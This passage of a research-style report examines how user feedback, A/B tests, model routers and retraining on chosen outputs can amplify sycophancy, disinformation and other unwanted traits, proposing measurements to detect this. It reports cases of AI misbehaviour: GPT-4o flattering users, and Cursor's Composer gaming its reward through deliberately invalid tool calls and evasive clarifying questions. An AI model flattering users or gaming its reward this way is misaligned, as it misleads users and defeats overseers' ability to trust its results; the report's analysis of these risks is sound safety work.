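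A large relative increase can also amount to very few messages. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent after rejection fine-tuning, but that was only about five more pitches out of 1,024. Its share of sales contests won rose by just 0.08 points, so there was almost no gain in sales success to explain the increase. If we treat the messages as independent, the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is the only increase in the table clearly larger than chance would produce.

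El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Both models again became more successful, but only 13 of the 20 comparisons showed more of the unwanted trait. Populism and sales misrepresentation rose for both models under both methods. On average, disinformation in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The untrained models' results also differed between the two experiments, although the audience had no influence on them. The untrained Llama's disinformation rate on social media, for example, was 7.78 per cent in one and 5.86 per cent in the other. Changes of a percentage point or two may therefore have little to do with training.

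El and Zou showed human participants pairs of sales pitches to test whether real people shared the simulated customers' preferences. Participants chose the pitch from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation. This is good evidence that the model had become more persuasive. But the 925 choices came from 38 people judging only 49 pairs, so they were less independent than the paper's statistical test assumes. El and Zou also did not test whether people preferred the misleading pitches, or study human choices in either of the other two markets. They acknowledge that real users might know enough to reject invented facts.

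The researchers could have checked for selection before training by comparing the messages the audience chose with those it rejected. If the chosen messages contained invented numbers more often, the audience's choices favoured disinformation. If not, the rise in disinformation must have come from something else, such as the fine-tuning itself. Training another copy of the model on randomly chosen messages would have helped separate these explanations. Without such a comparison, the study shows that some traits became more common after training, but not how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

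### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Willison (2025) called that explanation "relatively thin" and welcomed the more detailed account that followed on 2 May.

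The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

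Testing each change separately can miss a problem that appears only when the changes are combined. Suppose that under the existing rewards, agreeing with a mistaken user scores 0.16 lower than correcting them, and each of three changes raises the relative score of agreeing by 0.07. Agreeing still scores 0.09 lower with any one change and 0.02 lower with any two. With all three, it scores 0.05 higher, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI could have looked for such a reversal by measuring the gap under the combined reward, then removing one change at a time.

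OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish how it weighted the rewards or a measured rate of sycophancy, so we cannot tell how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. The explanation is plausible because several studies of human approval found that people often prefer agreeable responses.

The tests before release gave conflicting results. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The testers' impressions were therefore the only basis for holding back the update.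 OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

After the release, OpenAI monitored feedback and early use for two days. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI tried to reduce the effect quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

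A small test with matched prompts could have measured what made the experts uneasy. Each pair of prompts would present the same decision or factual claim, once with the user in favour and once with the user against. If the new version's answers had followed the user's opinion more often than the old version's did, OpenAI would have had specific evidence against the release. Running the test with memory switched on and off would also have shown whether memory made the problem worse. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process.

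The A/B test could also have helped if OpenAI had analysed the responses as well as the ratings, since either better help or more flattery can raise the approval rate. An evaluator could have taken conversations from both groups in which users proposed something risky, and counted how often each version encouraged the proposal. If the version with the higher approval rate also gave more encouragement, that would have been a clear reason to investigate.

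### Training on programmers' reactions

Programmers often find out quickly whether a suggestion works, so their reactions should be a better guide to quality than ratings of personal advice. Cursor's results partly support this. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that a version of Tab trained on accepted and rejected suggestions made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with an acceptance rate 28 per cent higher. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. If the earlier acceptance rate was 30 per cent, for example, rejections fell by about 30 per cent. Training on user feedback appears to have made Tab less likely to interrupt programmers with useless suggestions.

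In later work at Cursor, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found through A/B tests that training on live use made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13 per cent. The model also responded 10.3 per cent faster. But training had at times rewarded behaviour that avoided a bad score without helping the user, a form of reward hacking.

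Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer had written an invalid call to a tool, such as a command that reads files or runs programs. Composer learned to exploit this by making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that those failures didn't count against it. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores -1 and a discarded example scores 0. An invalid call then has a higher expected score than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below 50 per cent. Cursor fixed the problem by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

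The other exploit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. This was harder to recognise because asking a question is often the right thing to do. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question. A flaw in the reward kept this advantage in place however rarely Composer edited code. The share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

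If Composer asks questions instead of attempting risky edits, a measure based only on completed edits could make this look like an improvement. Suppose programmers make 100 requests, 80 easy and 20 risky, and keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones. If Composer attempts everything, they keep 80 of 100 edits. If it attempts only the easy ones, they keep 72 of 80, or 90 per cent. The rate rises by ten points, but programmers get eight fewer useful edits. A developer should therefore track the number of useful edits per request as well as the share of edits that users keep.

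Similarly, a rise in the share of discarded examples would have given early warning of the broken tool calls. Whenever a training system discards some results, the developer should count them for each model version. A version that produces more of them may be avoiding the evaluator.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live use, because real users want to finish their work and complain when they can't. This is convincing for faults that programmers notice soon, such as a broken command, but less so for faults that appear after the feedback has been collected. Users usually react to Composer's edits within an hour, so an edit with a security flaw that someone discovers a month later would still have counted as a success.

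### Selecting releases for retention

Developers can also select for user response without training on it, by releasing whichever version does better in an A/B test. Retention, the share of users who return after a given time, is a natural measure for a company that wants to keep its customers. OpenAI looks at patterns of use in these tests, but it does not say which patterns it counts or how much weight it gives them. In September 2025 it also bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. The purchase suggests that OpenAI values such tests, but does not show whether retention decides which model gets released.

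Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper from the chatbot company Chai Research that describes training chatbots for engagement, which means how much people use them. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback, including Chai's. They reasonably suggest that the training could have contributed, but nobody has compared the same chatbot with and without it, so the cause remains uncertain.

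Retention tests could favour unwanted traits. A model might end complete answers with unnecessary questions, avoid admitting ignorance in case the user tries a competitor, encourage emotional dependence, or recommend a paid upgrade when a free product would do. No public experiment has shown that retention tests caused any of these traits in a major assistant. Better answers also bring people back, and a yes-or-no release decision gives the company much less control over behaviour than training does, because the company can only choose among the versions that training has produced.

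Large companies can detect and select for an effect confined to very few users. Suppose 60 per cent of users return within a week, and a more flattering version raises this to 80 per cent, but only among the 2 per cent most susceptible to flattery. Overall retention rises to just 60.4 per cent. With about 240,000 users in each group, an A/B test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and the company may then release the flattering version without knowing that the gain came from flattering these users.

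A developer can test whether retention favours a particular trait by changing only that trait. For example, it could randomly assign some users to the normal assistant and others to a version that adds an unnecessary question to answers that are already complete. If the second group returns more often without completing more tasks, selecting for retention would favour the questions. The developer should also compare the effect across types of user, such as heavy users and people who mainly ask for personal advice. If the gain is concentrated among people who seem dependent on the assistant, the developer should investigate before release.

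### Checking each new version

To detect drift, a developer needs to take the same measurements of every version of the model. These should use a fixed set of matched prompts for each unwanted trait, so that a change in users' questions can't be mistaken for a change in the model. They should also use recent conversations, because the fixed set may not contain the details that trigger a harmful response. Some of the fixed prompts should stay out of training, because otherwise the model may improve on the test prompts but not elsewhere.

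The number of responses a developer needs to test depends on the size of the change they need to detect. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, like the one in Qwen's social media disinformation, they would need about 500 responses from each version. Detecting a rise from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, like the one in Qwen's sales misrepresentation, would take about 6,700 from each. A few hundred responses are enough to detect a sudden change in a common trait, but not a small increase in a rare and serious one.

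Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss gradual drift. If an unwanted trait became 0.2 percentage points more common with each update, no single increase would stand out in a test of 500 responses. But with an update every five hours, the trait would become 4.8 points more common in five days. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed reference, such as the last version that experts examined thoroughly.

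Frequent tests also produce false alarms. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a developer who tests one trait every five hours will get a false alarm about every four days, even if the model's behaviour never changes. Testing ten traits will produce two or three a day, and staff may start to ignore them. Repeating a failed test on fresh responses before acting removes most of these alarms, and a sizeable real change will usually show up again.

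Random samples of conversations are a poor way to find harm that affects a small group. If 5 per cent of conversations involve personal advice and the model behaves harmfully only with the 2 per cent of users who are most susceptible, the harm appears in about one conversation in 1,000. A random sample of 500 would miss it about 61 per cent of the time. If the developer instead draws all 500 from conversations about personal advice, the sample should contain about ten harmful ones.

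## Checking whether routing amplifies a favoured trait

A router can make a trait more common without altering any model, so tests of each new model version can miss the change. A developer therefore has to examine how the router divides traffic as well as how each model behaves.

### How a router learns

A router can learn from preference data collected beforehand. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes RouteLLM, a router that chooses between a strong model and a weak one. Its developers trained it on human comparisons, with some added labels, to predict which model's answer a person would prefer for a given message. If those people preferred agreement, the router could learn to pick the more agreeable model. RouteLLM also worked on new pairs of models without retraining, though less well when the models' differences in quality didn't follow the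 same pattern as in the original pair. A preference learned from one pair can therefore affect which of two other models answers a message, even if the raters never compared those two.

If an LLM judge supplies the training labels, its errors can reach the router too. Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, had four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model answer 51,689 questions and used one of the four as the judge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the largest model chose the right option 82.1 per cent of the time, but the judge gave full marks to only 58.3 per cent of its answers. Many answers got lower marks because they had run out of space. Sending a question to the largest model instead of the smallest raised the success rate by 15.9 points under the judge's marking, but by 28.9 points under the answer key. On medical questions, the judge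 overrated the two larger models because it rewarded confident, well-organised prose even when the chosen option was wrong.

Other routers learn from live feedback. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, point out that a deployed router gets feedback only on the model it chose. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the gambler who learns a slot machine's payout only by playing it. Wei and colleagues trained their router under this restriction by hiding the other models' results in existing benchmark data. During training, the router chose models at random according to its current probabilities, so it kept trying alternatives. In use, it always picks the model with the highest probability, so any feedback collected then would cover only the chosen model.

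### Learning from pairwise votes

Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, applied an algorithm called FGTS.CDB to routing. It considers many possible scoring rules, each of which gives every model a score for a given message, and tracks how plausible each rule is after the votes so far. For each message, it goes through five steps:

1. The router converts the message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
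2. It draws two scoring rules at random, favouring the more plausible ones.
3. It picks the top-scoring model under each rule, and both models answer.
4. The user votes for one of the two responses.
5. The router makes rules that predicted the vote more plausible, and those that did not less plausible.

The predictions use the Bradley–Terry model. A rule that scores model A 0.41 above model B predicts that A will win 60 per cent of votes, while a rule that scores them equally predicts 50 per cent. In the simplest version of the update, a vote for A multiplies the first rule's plausibility relative to the second by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4/0.5). The algorithm also gives a bonus to rules under which some model would beat the other pick, which makes it more likely to keep testing alternatives.

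Its designers measure success by regret, which is the best model's true score minus the average true score of the two models that answered. They proved that total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of messages, so the average regret per message shrinks towards zero. But the votes determine which model counts as best. If users vote for agreement, an algorithm that works perfectly will converge on the more agreeable model. As the algorithm becomes more certain, both rules will usually pick the same model, and a vote between two responses from the same model doesn't compare it with the others.

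The proof assumes that the numbers describing messages and models are perfect. When Chiang and colleagues produced these numbers with a standard OpenAI text-embedding model, regret kept accumulating at an almost constant rate. The router learned well only after they fine-tuned a text model on a small set of questions collected beforehand. They tested the router on benchmark data, so its behaviour with live users is unknown.

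### Two models with different rates of agreement

Suppose model A agrees with mistaken users in 30 per cent of its responses and model B in 10 per cent. At the approval rates from the earlier calculation (60 per cent for agreement and 50 per cent for correction), users approve 53 per cent of A's responses and 51 per cent of B's. The routing rule determines how much this two-point lead affects each model's share of traffic.

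| Routing rule | Traffic to model A | Mistaken users who get agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal traffic | 50% | 20% |
| Traffic proportional to approval | 51% | 20.2% |
| Shares multiplied by approval, 10 rounds | 59.5% | 21.9% |
| Shares multiplied by approval, 100 rounds | 97.9% | 29.6% |
| All traffic to the model with higher approval | 100% | 30% |

In the third and fourth rows, the router multiplies each model's current share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent, so the lead compounds. A router that sets shares in proportion to approval stays at 20.2 per cent however long it runs. Winner-takes-all routing raises the rate of agreement by half compared with equal traffic, although A's lead in approval is only two points.

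A developer would need about 10,000 ratings of each model for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With side-by-side voting, the developer would need about 4,900 votes if users chose the agreeing response in 60 per cent of pairs where only one response agreed and had no preference otherwise, because A would then win 52 per cent of votes. But about 60 responses from each model are enough to distinguish a 30 per cent rate of agreement from a 10 per cent rate, so a developer should measure the trait directly instead of waiting for a difference in approval.

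The router may choose a model before the difference in ratings is statistically significant. If it picks whichever model is ahead after 100 ratings of each, it will choose A about 61 per cent of the time, rising to 81 per cent after 1,000 ratings and 99.8 per cent after 10,000. More data makes the router more likely to choose the model users approve of more often, which in this example is the more sycophantic one.

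### The GPT-5 router

The GPT-5 router chose a model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It learned from users' preferences, their switches between models, and measured correctness, but OpenAI did not say how much each signal counted.

The weight on correctness could have reversed any preference for agreement. In the two-model example, A corrects mistaken users 70 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent. If the router's score is approval plus *k* times correctness, A scores 53 + 70*k* and B scores 51 + 90*k*. B scores higher whenever correctness has more than a tenth of the weight of approval (*k* > 0.1). This works only if someone measures correctness on messages from mistaken users, because a score based on coding problems alone might not distinguish the two models.

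Fortune reported that developers complained of worse performance after the launch and that many people blamed the router. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to the low-cost Go plan, according to release notes cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* describes as the fastest and cheapest model in its series.

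A secondhand account, *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), gives a possible reason. Over four months, the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent, but it had also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, apparently because people disliked waiting. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router. By the time of GPT-5.5, users could turn off automatic switching between the fast and reasoning models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*.

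If that account is right, people's use of the product selected against a router that gave them more carefully reasoned answers, because those answers were slower. The account does not show whether the router had favoured agreement. Checking that would require each model's rate of agreement and its share of messages from mistaken users.

### How an early lead can last

More traffic can give a model advantages unrelated to its initial quality. The model collects more feedback, which its developer can use to improve it, and the improvement attracts still more traffic. Once the router stops sending traffic to a model, its estimate for that model doesn't change. If B began with an unlucky run of ratings and later improved until users approved 60 per cent of its responses, a router that sent everything to A would receive no new ratings of B to show the improvement.

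Routing also affects what later models learn. If A handles 90 per cent of traffic, 28 per cent of responses to mistaken users will agree with them. Agreement will make up 31.8 per cent of the approved responses, because users approve it more often. With equal traffic, that share would be 23.1 per cent. A developer who trains the next model on approved responses would therefore be using more examples of agreement, even though neither existing model had changed.

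Even a system designed to compare routers fairly can leave some models rarely tested. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a platform where several routers each recommend a model for a user's question. The two models with the most recommendations answer, and the user votes without seeing the models' names, costs or response times. This prevents a model's reputation from influencing the vote, but flattery in its answer still can. A model that few routers recommend is seldom compared, so users' votes have little chance to correct the routers' low estimate of its quality. The platform gives priority to models with fewer past comparisons, but only when recommendations are tied.

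A router that has stopped learning creates the opposite problem, because it keeps sending traffic according to how its models used to behave. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* lists this staleness among the main ways routers fail. If an update makes A more sycophantic, a stale router will keep sending A its usual traffic, so the change will reach all of that traffic even though the router didn't select for it.

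### Routers that send nearly everything to one model

*When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) examined routing on RouterBench, a benchmark with recorded answers and costs from 11 models. As the budget increased, several routers sent nearly every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect selector, which used the recorded results to pick the cheapest of the models that did best on each question, chose GPT-4 for fewer than 20 per cent of questions. *LLMRank* (Agrawal and Gupta, 2025) removed questions that no model had solved and some small categories, and found that GPT-4 was the best choice for only 2.0 per cent of the remaining questions, compared with 28.9 per cent for the small Mistral 7B model.

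To find the cause, Lai and colleagues split the scores each router gave a model into the model's average score and the part that varied with the question. They then looked at cases where an expensive model and a cheaper one had done equally well. An unbiased router would favour each half the time.

| Type of router | Favours the expensive model | Using only average scores | 
|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's score) | 97.6% | 98.6% |
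| Nearest neighbours (copies results from similar questions) | 78.8% | 94.8% |
| Pairwise ranking (learns which model does better) | 81.6% | 92.6% |

The figures fell to between 46.0 and 49.4 per cent when only the part that varied by question was used. The routers had therefore learned that GPT-4 was better in general, and relied on this even when choosing in cases where GPT-4 had no advantage. In a separate simulation, the stronger model was chosen about 50 per cent of the time when there were only random errors, but adding a small fixed advantage for stronger models raised this to between 68 and 79 per cent.

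A trait that earns slightly more approval could spread in the same way. Model A's two-point lead comes entirely from messages where the user is mistaken. If the router cannot identify those messages, it may apply the lead to all messages and choose A whenever the two models are otherwise close. Lai and colleagues showed that a small average advantage can determine where a large share of traffic goes, though they did not test traits.

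Routers can also collapse onto the cheapest model. In Garg and Sagtani's training data, the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3 per cent of questions. Routers trained on these labels without adjustment chose it for every question. They still did so when the researchers replaced the question descriptions with random numbers, which confirmed that the routers had learned only which model was most often the right choice. After a collapse, users get the traits of whichever model the router favours. In the two-model example, the agreement rate would be 30 per cent if that model were A and 10 per cent if it were B.

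### What commercial routers respond to

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions covering coding, mathematics, office work and five other categories. It compared each router with a random one that chose between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that gave the same total cost. The commercial routers were all less accurate than the random one, by 1.0 to 10.5 percentage points. The difference was statistically clear for all but one router, which the researchers had fitted to their own training data. The result also held when the random router could choose only from models available to the commercial router.

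Routers should send harder questions to stronger models, but these routers hardly did. Wang and colleagues measured the association between a question's difficulty and the chosen model's ability on a scale from −1 to 1, and no router scored above 0.20. They blame the usual way of judging routers, by how many correct answers they get for the money. A strong model is likely to fail on the hardest questions too, so paying for one there gains little. It helps most on moderately hard questions, and it costs less to use when answers are short. Most of the routers instead chose a model by the question's source, sending nearly everything from one source to the same model.

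Routing by topic could concentrate a trait on the people it harms. Suppose 5 per cent of messages come from mistaken users, who approve of 53 per cent of model A's responses and 51 per cent of model B's. On all other messages, approval is 70 per cent for A and 71 per cent for B. B's overall approval is therefore higher, at 70.0 per cent against 69.2. A router that picked one model for everything would choose B, which would agree with 10 per cent of mistaken users. A router that could recognise mistaken users' messages, perhaps because many were about personal advice, would send them to A and the rest to B. Overall approval would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, but the rate of agreement with mistaken users would triple to 30 per cent.

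Wang and colleagues measured only accuracy and cost, so their results do not show whether any commercial router amplifies a favoured trait. Orca, one of the six routers, had the accuracy furthest below the random router's, but its traffic was not concentrated. It spread the queries from each source over dozens of models.

### When the provider and the user prefer different models

Each answer costs the provider money, while the main burden on a subscriber is waiting, so their interests can conflict. Mahmood (2026) analyses this conflict mathematically in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*. In his analysis, a provider sends a task to a standard or a reasoning model, and a user who gets a failed answer can try again or give up. The provider chooses its routing policy first, knowing how the user will respond.

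Suppose the standard model takes one minute, costs the provider 1 cent and succeeds half the time. The reasoning model takes 1.5 minutes, costs 3 cents and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. A user who keeps trying will wait an average of 2 minutes for a success from the standard model (1/0.5) and 1.7 minutes from the reasoning model (1.5/0.9). The provider's average cost per success is 2 cents with the standard model and 3.3 cents with the reasoning model. If the task is worth the wait to the user either way, the provider will choose the standard model although the user would be better off with the reasoning model.

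Mahmood also shows that a provider may want users to give up. If the user keeps trying the standard model, the provider pays 2 cents. If the user leaves after one failed attempt, it pays 1 cent plus half the cost of an abandoned task, which is mainly the risk of a cancelled subscription. The second case is cheaper when an abandoned task costs the provider less than 2 cents. The provider could then save money by slowing the model until the user no longer finds it worth trying again.

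The analysis is purely theoretical and does not include sycophancy, but it suggests how routing to minimise cost could favour sycophancy. Mahmood notes that providers can infer a failure from user behaviour, such as a follow-up message or a complaint. A wrong answer that the user accepts therefore looks like a success. If users also accepted a fifth of the standard model's wrong answers, its apparent success rate would rise from 50 to 60 per cent, and its apparent cost per success would fall from 2 to 1.7 cents. A router that minimised this apparent cost would favour a model that persuades users to stop asking, even if they never gave it a thumbs-up.

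### What spreads traffic out

Cost can outweigh a small lead in approval. Wei and colleagues' router maximises a weighted quality score minus a weighted cost, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If quality means approval and has a weight of 0.8, A's two-point lead is worth 0.016. With the remaining weight of 0.2 on cost, B wins if A's cost is more than 0.08 higher. If A is cheaper, cost adds to its lead. Spreading traffic across models can also be worthwhile. In tests on eight tasks, the router scored slightly higher than the largest model alone (70.8 against 68.5 per cent) at a seventh of the cost.

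Varied tasks have a similar effect when models have different strengths. Agrawal and Gupta's perfect selector used all 11 models. A version of their own router that balanced quality and cost scored 79.4 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 81.2 per cent and cost about twelve times as much. They warn that routers that ignore cost often send nearly all questions to one strong model.

Some routers are designed to try models that have little user feedback. The router in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) adds an allowance to each model's estimated user satisfaction, and the allowance is larger when there is less feedback. If B's estimate is 51 per cent with an allowance of five points, and A's is 53 per cent with an allowance of one point, the router ranks B higher on satisfaction, at 56 per cent to A's 54. The router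 also tracks the cumulative shortfall in satisfaction against a target, and gives satisfaction more weight relative to cost as the shortfall grows. A fallback model with a known satisfaction rate ensures that the target is achievable.

This kind of exploration corrects early bad luck, but it does not remove a real user preference. Once B has enough ratings, its allowance shrinks, and the router's estimates reflect users' slight preference for A. A satisfaction target won't help either if users are satisfied when the model agrees with them.

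A developer can also route by risk instead of approval. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a self-published investigation, reports that on 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced a routing system for users in acute distress. It also reports that users' data later that month showed the system silently moving conversations to a separate safety model. If that model handled distress more carefully, the router would have made harmful responses rarer in these conversations, although people may object to being switched without notice. Other routers could make harmful responses more common. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* cites a benchmark on which routers that sort messages by category sometimes sent jailbreak attempts (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) to weaker and less safe models.

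### Routing inside a single model

Some language models, called mixture-of-experts models, contain a different kind of router. This small internal router chooses which parts of the network, called experts, process each input, often token by token. The router and experts usually train together, and an approved response can change them only through a training update, whereas a router among separate models can move traffic from A to B without changing either model.

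Research on experts shows why equal traffic does not rule out selection. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Routing in Gradient Space*, found that standard load-balancing methods made experts' traffic more even but barely changed how far each expert concentrated on one task. Equal traffic among separate models can be misleading in the same way. Models A and B might each receive half of all messages, but if A receives every message from a mistaken user, it would agree with 30 per cent of those users.

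### Measuring the router's effect

None of these studies measured whether a router spread an unwanted trait in a deployed product. They measured accuracy, cost or user preference, mostly on benchmarks, so amplification by routing is still a plausible risk with no documented case.

A developer can check whether routing amplifies agreement with mistaken users by using information that a routing system should already record. The developer first gives every model the same matched prompts and measures how often each one agrees with mistaken users. The developer then samples real messages from mistaken users and finds out which model produced the response each user saw. In a cascade, this may not be the model that answered first.

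Suppose the router sends 60 per cent of all messages to A, but 80 per cent of those from mistaken users. The developer can then compare three rates of agreement:

| How messages reach the models | Mistaken users who get agreement |
|---|---|
| At random, in equal shares | 20% |
| At random, with 60% to model A | 22% |
| By the actual router | 26% |

The router has added six points compared with equal traffic. Two points come from A's larger share of all messages, and the other four come from which messages the router sends to A. Cutting A's overall share would do little to reduce those four points if the router still sent A most of the mistaken users.

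To test whether approval is responsible, the developer can assign a small random sample of messages to models without consulting the router. Approval rates in ordinary traffic are not comparable, because one model may receive harder questions than another. If mistaken users in the random sample approve A's responses more often than other models' responses, and the difference disappears among responses that correct them, the router's feedback is rewarding agreement. The developer should repeat the test whenever the router or one of its models changes.

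## Tracing how traits pass through reuse

Reusing a model can carry a trait into new systems, whereas a router only decides which existing model answers a message. The builders of the new systems may never have tested the original model for that trait. Users can also pass traits on by copying set-ups that work well for other people.

A model can share a trait with its parent because it inherited the trait or because both learned it from similar data. To distinguish these cases, a developer can build one descendant from a parent with the trait and another from a parent without it, keeping everything else the same. If the descendants differ in the trait, this kind of reuse passes it on.

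Such a test shows that a trait was passed on but not that it was selected for, since a descendant can inherit a trait that never made outputs more likely to be reused. To find out whether people's choices favoured the trait, the developer has to compare the outputs people reused with those they passed over. If 30 per cent of each group has the trait, reuse passes it on without favouring it.

### Retraining on outputs that people chose

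The image generator Midjourney generates four images for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged images, and developers can train new models on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when each model in a series trains on the outputs that people picked from the previous one.

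In this analysis, the current model produces *K* outputs and a user picks one. The chance of picking each output is proportional to e^(*r*), where the reward *r* measures how much people like that output. The next model learns to produce exactly the mix of outputs that users picked.

When *K* is large, one round multiplies the probability of each output by e^(*r*) and rescales the results. This is the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback with an optimisation strength β of 1, and *t* rounds have the same effect as β = *t*. Nobody has to calculate a reward or show the model the rejected outputs. If people publish only the outputs they like, and developers train on those outputs, later models will shift towards those preferences even if no developer intended it.

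Selection is weaker when people choose among fewer options. Suppose 20 per cent of responses agree with a mistaken user, and people pick an agreeing response over a correcting one 60 per cent of the time. One round of selection raises the share of agreeing responses to 23.2 per cent with two options and 25.1 per cent with four. The share after one round cannot exceed 27.3 per cent, however many options there are.

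Ferbach and colleagues prove that each round raises the average of e^(*r*) by at least

((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Var(e^(*r*)) / e^(*R*)

where Var is the variance among the current model's outputs and *R* is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach. The rise continues until all outputs earn the same reward. In the end, the model produces only the first model's highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions. A trait that has no effect on reward ends up at whatever rate it had among those outputs, which may be higher or lower than its rate in the first model overall.

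The theorem assumes that people's tastes never change and that each model perfectly learns the outputs they pick. It therefore doesn't show how well a real model learns the trait, which a developer still has to measure.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and a program standing in for users kept 2,500 to train the next version. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, aeroplanes crowded out the other categories over ten rounds. In another run, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in the category it assigned to each image. The mix of categories again became increasingly uneven, although the reward was not tied to any particular category, presumably because some were easier for the classifier to recognise.

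Mixing in original data limits this shift. In the earlier approval example, selection multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting responses by 1.2 each round. If every training set includes some of the original data, in which 20 per cent of responses agree, the share of agreeing responses settles at a lower level than it would without that data.

| Original data in each training set | Eventual share of agreeing responses |
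|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 25% | 32% |
| 50% | 23% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. The KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(*K* − 1)), where λ is the ratio of curated to original data. The limit applies only when λ is below 1/(*K* − 1), meaning that curated data makes up less than 1/*K* of the training set. With four options and 10 per cent curated data, the divergence stays below 0.41. Mixing in original data restrains selection but does not cancel it, because the average of e^(*r*) still ends up higher than in the original data.

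In the image experiment, a training set with one third curated images kept the ten categories roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. Original data protected less well against deliberate distortion of the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) also used CIFAR-10 and found that adding real images moved the model back towards the real mix, but a limited amount did not overcome the distortion.

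The original data must also be free of the trait, or at least contain no more of it than before. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large image dataset collected from the web, already contains generated images. Similarly, a developer who downloads new, supposedly human text each year may be adding more approved model outputs. A fixed collection from before the first round avoids this problem but gradually goes out of date.

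### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that a trait can pass to another model through a model's outputs even after a developer removes every output that shows the trait. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction about cats, and afterwards it names the cat as its favourite animal more often.

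Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student when both started from the same model, but not when they started from independently trained ones. Their explanation is that training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, this can also bring the student closer to the teacher on subjects the outputs never mention.

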